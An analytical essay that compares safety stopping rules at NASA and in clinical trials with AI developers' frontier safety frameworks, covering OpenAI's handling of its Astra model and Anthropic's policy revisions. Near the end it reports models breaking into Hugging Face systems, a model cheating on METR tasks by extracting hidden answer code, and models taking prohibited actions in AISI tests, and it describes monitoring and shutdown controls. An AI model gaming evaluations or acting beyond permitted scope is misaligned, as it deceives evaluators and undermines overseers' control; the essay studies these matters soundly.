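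Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her account of choosing the three most controversial rule violations in the Commission's first volume and finding actions "completely in accordance with NASA rules". If she is right, enforcing the rules more strictly would not have saved Challenger, because the rules allowed Mulloy to waive the constraint.

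The sociologist Charles Perrow, known for his studies of industrial accidents, objected that Vaughan's explanation relied too much on culture and too little on power. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he argued that people with authority over the schedule had overruled those who saw the danger.

There is evidence for both accounts. Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly under normal conditions, because tests showed that the backup ring would respond in the first moments of ignition. That is what Vaughan would predict. But some engineers never accepted the joint. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" in 1977, and Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that a failure could kill the crew. On the night before the launch, by Boisjoly's account, no Thiokol engineer spoke in favour of launching. These engineers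 had not normalized the danger, or no longer did, and they still lost the argument.

Vaughan's explanation seems to fit the years of waivers better, and Perrow's the final evening. The two explanations suggest different remedies. If a standard changes gradually without anyone noticing, it helps to write down the original and have outsiders compare it with current practice. If managers can overrule people who have noticed, those people need a veto that the managers cannot withdraw. NASA appeared to have given Thiokol such a veto, since Hardy would not launch without its consent, but Thiokol's managers had to satisfy NASA as a customer.

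### The Artemis hydrogen limit

Loosening a standard does not always lead towards an accident. NASA's moon rocket burns liquid hydrogen, whose tiny molecules escape easily through seals. During fuelling, some leaks into the housing around the connection between the ground equipment and the rocket, where sensors measure its concentration. For Artemis I, in 2022, the limit was 4%, about the lowest concentration at which hydrogen will burn in ordinary air.

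Before Artemis II, NASA raised the hydrogen limit to 16%. Stephen Clark of Ars Technica (2026) reports in *NASA has a new problem to fix before the next Artemis II countdown test* that the rocket programme had tested the cavity and the system that purges it with gas, and that hydrogen at 16% had not ignited. This is a reasonable basis for a change, because purging with an inert gas displaces the oxygen that hydrogen needs to burn, so a limit derived from ordinary air could be stricter than necessary.

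The first full fuelling rehearsal began on 2 February. Hydrogen built up around the connection, so the team stopped the flow and let the hardware warm so the seals could settle back into place. They eventually filled the rocket, but near the end of the countdown the ground launch sequencer stopped it automatically because the leak had suddenly worsened, according to a report reposted on Slashdot. The Silicon Graybeard (2026), a spaceflight blog, reports that the hydrogen concentration had exceeded 16%, higher than in any leak during the Artemis I campaign.

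NASA replaced the seals and partly filled the tank on 12 February to test them. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, reported "materially lower leak rates". The team completed a second full rehearsal on 19 February, according to Starlust's *Artemis II second wet dress rehearsal* (2026). The next day, Dunn reported in *NASA pushes for March lunar mission after fixing dangerous hydrogen leak* (2026) that NASA was aiming for March. The mission flew on 1 April.

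Clark points out that in the three years between the flights, NASA chose to accept a larger leak instead of fixing the connection, which it now plans to redesign before Artemis III. jatan.space's *Moon Monday #261* criticises both the test and NASA's communications, and notes that the leak came from the same area that had caused problems on Artemis I, which needed seven fuelling attempts. The Silicon Graybeard argues that NASA builds these rockets one at a time, so a repair that works on one may not work on the next.

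Clark's point about the three years is the most serious, because the old limit served two purposes. It kept the hydrogen too dilute to burn, and a reading above it warned engineers that a seal was failing. The ignition tests show only that more hydrogen can be present without a fire, not that a seal leaking four times as much is working properly or that the leak will stay at that level. A programme could keep both protections by stopping at 16% and requiring an investigation at 4%.

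Still, NASA acted differently in February 2026 than it had over the O-rings in 1985, when it kept flying the Shuttle after erosion passed the predicted maximum. When hydrogen passed the new limit, the team stopped, changed the seals and tested them before trying again, without raising the limit a second time.

### Telling a justified revision from erosion

These cases suggest four tests for a change to a safety limit. The tests apply equally to organisations that write their own rules, including AI developers such as Anthropic, which has revised its safety policy.

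| Test | O-ring erosion, 1984–86 | Artemis hydrogen, 2022–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there new evidence about the danger? | Laboratory tests at first, but the 1985 nozzle damage contradicted the predictions | Ignition tests at the new limit |
| Was the decision made away from a deadline? | No, managers renewed it before each launch | Yes, between missions |
| Did someone independent approve it? | No, the booster manager issued the waivers | Unclear, and the rocket's own programme ran the tests |
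| Is the reason public? | No, even senior managers did not know of the constraint | Yes, although some press reports in early February still gave the old limit |

New evidence can justify changing a criterion only if it could have counted against the change. A record of safe flights is weaker evidence than it looks. If each Shuttle launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 successes in a row, the record Mulloy cited on the eve of Challenger's launch. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared relying on past successes to Russian roulette. Similarly, Artemis II's safe launch does not prove that 16% was the right limit. The lowest concentration at which the gas did ignite would be a better guide, because it would show how much margin the limit leaves. The revised radar limit in the lightning rules left such a margin.

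The timing of a waiver matters because an approaching deadline gives people a reason to grant it. In March 1983 NASA waived its requirement for a working backup in the booster joints less than a week before a launch. Two officials told the Commission that NASA did this so the flight could go ahead, but the official who signed the waiver denied any connection.

A strict ban on late changes would also have ruled out Thiokol's 53°F limit and made Mulloy's complaint about new criteria on the eve of launch look like good discipline. Late restrictions should be easier to make than late relaxations, because a mistaken restriction usually causes a delay, while a mistaken relaxation can kill the crew. The Artemis launch director's discretion over weather hazards already works this way.

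As its main organisational remedy, the Columbia board recommended an independent engineering authority with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive technical requirements, and it would also decide what counts as an anomaly. The power to classify anomalies is as important as the power to grant waivers, because NASA classified neither the O-ring erosion nor the 2002 foam strike in a way that forced senior managers to deal with it.

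Publishing the reason for a waiver lets people outside the programme check whether it still holds. The Columbia board found more than 3,000 waivers covering Shuttle parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and NASA had not reviewed over a third of them in ten years. If each waiver had carried an expiry date, someone would have had to justify it again. One edition of the Shuttle's *LAUNCH COMMIT CRITERIA AND BACKGROUND* is stricter about weather, and provides that its weather constraints, including those on air temperature, "shall not be waived". They can be changed only by revision, so anyone who wants a looser limit has to justify it for all future launches, not just the current one.

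## The stopping conditions AI developers have written

AI developers write most of their stopping conditions as if-then commitments. Karnofsky gave the basic form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank: if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay deployment if necessary. Karnofsky argues that such rules are attractive because people can agree on them while disagreeing about whether the danger is close.

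Developers publish these commitments in policies called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve kept the promise and six broke it.

A monitoring committee stops a trial for safety when patients seem to be coming to harm. An if-then commitment takes effect earlier, when a model becomes able to cause harm, and stops the work only if the required safeguards are missing. A developer with those safeguards in place can continue past the threshold, so the commitment is more like a launch commit criterion than a trial's stopping boundary.

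### From a test score to a halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice trying to make a known weapon. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so a model can reach the threshold even if rival chatbots already offer the same help.

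OpenAI tests for this ability at each of the five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. Its staff use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best supporting software they have, because a determined attacker would try to do the same. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand that, if reached, suggests the model may have the capability. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

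The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study. The group also considers how reliable the tests were, so a score alone does not determine its decision.

If the model has reached High, OpenAI needs safeguards before releasing it. OpenAI might argue that malicious users can't get past the model's refusals, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trusted people have access. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. The advisory group then recommends releasing the model or strengthening the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI doesn't release the model until its leadership judges the risk "sufficiently minimized", but it can continue developing the model under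 suitable security.

Reaching the upper threshold, Critical, also stops development. A model is Critical if it could help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known pathogens, or could carry out the whole process of making a biological weapon without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which it had not done when it published the framework in April 2025. The halt therefore ends when OpenAI writes a standard it considers good enough, although a separate clause requires adequate safeguards throughout the development of a Critical model.

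### How the policies fill the six parts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The table compares it with OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which OpenAI still used when it assessed its Astra model in August 2026.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, to commit sabotage and to automate research | Ability in biology and chemistry, in cyberattack and in improving AI itself |
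| Limit | A written description for each ability, with some numbers for automated research | Written descriptions of High and Critical, with some numbers for self-improvement |
| Times of checking | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis for a much more capable model | Before each release that the framework covers, and during development if OpenAI foresees a severe risk then |
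| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides and a board committee oversees |
| Action | Delay development and deployment, in two scenarios that depend on competitors | At High, withhold release until safeguards are adequate; at Critical, halt development until standards exist |
| Route for overriding | In one scenario, the duty to delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Leadership may reject the group's advice, and OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival has gone ahead without comparable ones |

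The most exact limits concern AI systems that speed up AI research. One of OpenAI's tests for its "Critical" threshold is whether a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. One of Anthropic's tests is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

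Both tests are hard to use as stopping rules. OpenAI calls its own a lagging indicator, since it would be met only after months of extremely fast progress. Anthropic has revised its definition twice since February 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it decided that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Both companies therefore have a second test, based on whether AI could do the researchers' work.

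Most of the other limits depend on judgement. Under one of OpenAI's definitions, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. For its higher thresholds, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety.

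Neither company has an equivalent of the data monitoring committee. The Safety Advisory Group has access to the evidence, as a committee would, but its members run the company whose product they are judging. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, must also approve a risk report if competitors' behaviour is a major part of the case for going ahead. Anthropic does not have to use an outside reviewer unless the trust asks for one or the company has heavily redacted a report on a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. The reviewer can publish criticism but cannot stop the company from going ahead.

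OpenAI's rules for overriding its safeguards are stricter than the waiver system that failed in the Space Shuttle program. OpenAI can relax a safeguard in response to a rival only if it confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A similar duty to announce changes would have exposed the O-ring waivers.

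Google DeepMind's framework commits the company to less. Stelling and colleagues found that it covers a wide range of dangers, including manipulation by AI systems, and ties thresholds to specific levels of security against model theft. But the company does not define the "heightened risk of severe harm" that its thresholds represent, and it lists measures that it "may" take when a model reaches one. It describes its thresholds for AI systems that pursue their own goals as "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

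### How firm the halting clauses are

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that ignored a criterion got 0%, and one that met it perfectly would have got 100%. A commitment worded as "we may consider" earned less than one worded as "we will". After the first round, two more researchers checked every score for consistency.

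Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. The benchmark is demanding, since a company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would still have scored only 54%. But that is three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting one another's clauses.

One criterion was whether a company commits to halting development when it can't put the required safeguards in place. No company scored above 50%. The four that reached it each left a gap:

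- OpenAI promised to halt development at Critical, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause training of more capable models, but used weaker language about models it had already deployed. It has since replaced this version of its policy.
- Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that merely matched what was already available would not count.
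- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

The other eight, including Google DeepMind, scored 25% or below. An if-then commitment also depends on knowing whether a safeguard is adequate, and no company had published a measurable standard for that. As an example of such a standard, Stelling and colleagues suggest requiring that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) succeed less than 1% of the time.

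The rankings are less reliable than the findings about particular clauses. Anyone can check the wording of a halting clause, and SaferAI quotes the passages behind its scores. But SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that it ranked third. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, mainly because it graded only the text of the frameworks, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company can also score well for having a threshold that is too high to be useful.

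A good score also does not prove that a company will keep its commitments. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's cyberattack thresholds. This is comparable to a launch programme removing a wind limit soon after the wind has exceeded it.

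A forum post called *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues more broadly that people writing stopping conditions in 2020 would have listed signs of deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and that developers have since seen such signs and carried on. The argument's weakness is that someone who invents a rule afterwards can choose one that developers have already broken. But without conditions written at the time, nobody can establish how far the standard has moved, which was Vaughan's concern about NASA.

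Some governments now require frameworks by law. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to managing risk, including the risks of models they use only internally. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues think it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. These fines give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company that says only that it "may" pause can hardly violate that commitment by continuing.

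### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter levels for more capable models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote in the policy that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models outgrew the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

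Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. But it has moved the most demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

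Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so if Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The old policy also gave Anthropic's staff an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The same problem arises whenever an organization applies its own stopping rule and would lose something by triggering it. Clinical trials reduce the problem by giving the unblinded results to people who wouldn't bear the losses from stopping. Anthropic instead made the consequences of crossing a threshold less severe,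 and it now promises to publish its risk assessment even when it goes ahead.

A duty to delay survives in the current version for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. It applies in two scenarios:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
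- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

If the race is close and even one serious competitor is careless, neither applies. Uncertainty also favours continuing, because Anthropic has no duty to delay without clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Under NASA's lightning standard, by contrast, a team that lacks evidence of safety cannot launch. Since April the policy has said explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, but this is not a stopping rule, since any company can pause without a policy.

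Karnofsky, who promoted if-then commitments in 2024, led the development of version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic could have written that its commitment was conditional, and that the policy's text had clearly set out when it would pause.

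Williams and Freund's account of the earlier versions supports part of each position. The pledge had an escape clause, but it was in a footnote. In the first version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. A careful reader in 2025 could have known the pledge was conditional, but someone who had read only the summary would have thought it firm.

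Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They thought it better to drop the pledge openly and publish more. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a dangerously capable model, that it largely evaluates its own work, and that other companies will weaken their policies without offering more transparency in return. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation to solve it.

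Anthropic removed one of its limits just as its models were approaching it. The previous policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model crossed the lower one if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the company then had to show how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the lower threshold and kept only the higher one. The immediate loss was small, because Anthropic still published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage.

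Of the four tests for a justified revision, version 3.0 does best on openness, because Anthropic published its reasons in detail, and worst on evidence. Anthropic had learned that competitors might not follow its example, that governments seemed unlikely to regulate and that some safeguards were harder to build than it had hoped. None of that shows that a model without those safeguards is less dangerous than Anthropic thought in 2023. The argument may still justify the decision as a judgement about competition.

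### The Critical threshold and Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Its staff had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests and discussions with experts.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access and automated monitoring wherever Astra acted as an agent, able to use tools and take steps by itself. The company was already tightening security because in July other models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

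By 18 August some Astra training and testing met the new requirements and was running, but a "significant number" of tasks remained paused, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Safety research had priority to resume. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, as saying that teams would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their work to meet the requirements before proceeding.

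On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the first model the company had placed at this level. Two days later OpenAI began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The company reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

| What the framework provided for | What OpenAI did |
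|---|---|
| Extra safeguards during development once it forecasts that a model will reach Critical | Imposed them on 7 August, when it could not rule Critical out |
| A halt to further development at Critical until it has specified adequate standards | Paused only the work that did not meet its new controls |
| An update to the framework, which it expected to make before any model reached Critical | Was still planning the update on 18 August |
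| Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release | Released the model in stages, with its cyber abilities restricted |

Whether OpenAI followed its own halting clause depends on when the clause took effect. If it took effect on 7 August, all development of Astra should have stopped until the company had specified a Critical standard. If it took effect only on 1 September, when OpenAI formally placed Astra at Critical, the company had already spent weeks writing and applying new controls and could argue that it no longer had to halt development. The framework doesn't specify which date counts, whereas a trial protocol would, because it fixes both the boundary and the date of the analysis.

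OpenAI also decided whether its new controls met a Critical standard. A critic had anticipated this difficulty in a 2025 forum post. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

Still, OpenAI acted before it had proof, as a launch team does with a doubtful reading, and accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the threshold, because the Hugging Face break-in gave the company a strong reason to improve its security anyway. The threshold at least gave staff a definition to test Astra against and made it harder for OpenAI to stay silent about the result.

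The controls OpenAI wrote that summer are more precise than the threshold that prompted them. When the company's monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the burden of proof is on the people who want to continue.

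Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for each stage from training to release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now trains models with no internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research tasks, the company has a mechanism that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

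The internet rule is close to a launch commit criterion, because a computer can check for a connection and stop the work without anyone having to interpret "many" or "hardened". The 35 seconds start at the instruction, so a dangerous action could continue for much longer if the monitors miss it or staff hesitate. The rule covers a model that escapes its test environment, which is easier to detect than an ability to cause catastrophe.

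## What can be measured when the harm itself cannot

Clinical trial investigators can measure the harm itself and compare how often it occurs in two groups. AI developers can't do this with catastrophes, partly because there are no past cases. OpenAI can have a computer check whether a model has reached the internet, but no comparable check shows whether a model is about to cause a catastrophe.

### Why catastrophe cannot be an endpoint

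An endpoint is the outcome that investigators measure to judge a treatment, such as death or stroke. The committee monitoring torcetrapib recognised the drug's danger by comparing deaths. A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe can't use the catastrophe as its endpoint, because it has to take effect before one happens.

A developer would also have no control group. Investigators can compare patients who received a drug with patients who did not, but nobody can compare the world after a model's release with the same world without it. If a deadly outbreak followed a release, people would have to work out from the details whether the model had contributed, much as the vaccine reviewers did with a handful of neurological cases.

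Carpenter and Ezell (2024) add in *An FDA for AI?* that results from different AI models are hard to pool. A drug regulator can pool results from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. But if a company retrains an AI model slightly or connects it to new tools, it is unclear whether earlier results still apply. Drug regulators also know where to look for most harms, such as liver damage, which they have measured for decades. A more capable AI model can create dangers that nobody has thought to list.

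It is tempting to treat a clean record as evidence instead. Suppose developers have released 20 advanced models without a catastrophe, and that each release carried the same risk p, independent of the others. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)²⁰. At 95% confidence, the record rules out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.139, so 20 clean releases show only that the risk per release is below about 14%. Lower bounds need far longer records:

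| Risk per release to rule out | Clean releases needed |
|---|---|
| 14% | 20 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At one release a month, the 1% bound would take about 25 years to establish.

The 14% figure is an upper bound on the risk and should not be read as an estimate of it. The Space Shuttle's 24 successful flights before Challenger gave an upper bound of about 12% per flight, and the programme lost two craft in 135 flights overall, or about 1.5%. But anyone who claims that a risk is lower than the bound needs evidence beyond the record itself, such as knowledge of how the system works.

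Even the 14% assumes that the releases are alike, and there is good evidence that they aren't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that outside testers assessed in June 2026, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra solved the test in every run it completed, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in all 12 runs.

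The test was easier than attacking a well-defended company would be. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These flaws limit what the result implies about real companies, but the warning against pooling largely holds, because someone who relied on Sol's failures would have badly misjudged the next model.

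### How a plausible surrogate failed

Medical researchers often study outcomes that are too slow or too rare to wait for, so they may use a surrogate endpoint, a substitute measure that is quicker or easier to observe. The lingering bacteria in the CAMERA2 trial were a surrogate of this kind. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the 1980s, a surrogate that seemed just as sensible proved badly misleading.

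Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These people are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs can suppress the extra beats. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes the original hypothesis that suppressing the beats would improve survival. The investigators randomly assigned a drug or a placebo only to patients whose extra beats a trial drug had already suppressed, so the drugs had succeeded on the surrogate in these patients before the comparison began.

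The investigators stopped testing two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that, after an average of ten months, the final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%), a difference with a z-score of about 4.

A doctor treating such patients would have struggled to notice the extra deaths. At the trial's rates, one or two of every 20 people taking the drugs would have died in ten months, compared with about one of every 20 taking none. The treated patients' heart tracings would also have looked better.

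*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors then applied CAST's warning too broadly, extending it to people with other heart conditions although the trial had enrolled only survivors of heart attacks. Evidence for or against a surrogate comes from a particular group of patients and may not hold for another group, and AI developers face the same problem with every new model.

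### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, the surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it has to capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, the second requirement is

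P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

In words, once someone knows a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should add nothing to a prediction of the outcome.

Extra heartbeats met the first requirement, because patients who had more of them were more likely to die. They failed the second because the drugs that reduced them also increased deaths in some way that the count of beats didn't reflect. A patient whose count was low because of a drug was therefore in more danger than one whose count was low without it. Cholesterol levels failed similarly with torcetrapib, which improved them but increased deaths.

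Checking a surrogate against this criterion requires data on both the surrogate and the outcome it stands for. Nobody has outcome data for AI catastrophes, so no surrogate for them can be shown to meet the criterion. The criterion can still help show where a surrogate might fail. The "treatment" in AI development is whatever the developer changes, such as the size of a training run or the method of safety training. A surrogate is weak if such a change could alter the danger without altering the score, or improve the score without reducing the danger.

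### Capability scores

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

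| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A rule that halted development at 40 hours would have let Sol's development continue on the first estimate and stopped it on the other two. Long tasks are also scarce. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January update (2026) took people eight hours or more, so discarding even a few attempts at those leaves little data.

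Fixing a counting method in advance, as METR did, doesn't make it suitable for a safety rule. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how well a model does honest work. But it also lowers a model's score for breaking through restrictions to reach its goal, and that behavior is part of what developers fear.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. That judgement was reasonable, but it was not based on the measurement. Arguments from a trend are also least reliable for a model that departs from it, as AISI learned from its prediction about Zero Energy.

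Capability scores meet the first requirement of Prentice's criterion better than the second. A model that can't break into a network can't do much damage that way, so higher scores plausibly mean more danger. But a developer can greatly change the danger without changing the score, by restricting access or letting someone steal the model. The scores are also lower bounds on what a model can do, as OpenAI acknowledges in its framework. AISI believes that the models it tested on Zero Energy are probably more capable than its results show.

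### Trials of help to novices

Most companies' thresholds for biological weapons concern how much a model helps people who lack expertise. Researchers call this help "uplift" and can test it in a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, participants used a harmless virus to attempt tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, and the other also had leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

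The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped, but it could easily have missed a real effect. The investigators had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, and with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The Ugandan blood trial also had enough participants but too few events.

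AI looked more helpful on less demanding measures. People with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it (P = 0.059). After seeing the results, the investigators pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The pooled estimate makes better use of the data, but it deserves less weight than an analysis planned beforehand.

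The researchers lowered the amount that counted as success on the virus task after the study had ended, but before they knew which group each participant belonged to, so they could not have chosen the new limit to favour either group.

This trial has the control group, countable events and null hypothesis that a stopping boundary needs. It also partly checks another stand-in for harm, scores on written biology tests. AI models had outperformed experts on those tests, and someone relying on the scores would probably have expected the models to help more in the laboratory than they did. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because text is a poor way to teach manual skills.

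A laboratory task is several steps from an attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. The trial also measured how novices performed on average, whereas a catastrophe might need only one unusually able or persistent person. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill in using them have continued to improve. The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and by the end of 2026 developers had released several generations of more capable models. Because a trial like this takes eight weeks to run and months to analyse, companies will usually have replaced the models it tested by the time the results are ready.

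### Misbehaviour in tests

To assess the danger that an AI system escapes its developers' control, testers look at what models do as well as what they can do. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (July 2026) reported that every model AISI had tested on cybersecurity sometimes tried to cheat by taking an action that was outside the task's scope or prohibited by the instructions. Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

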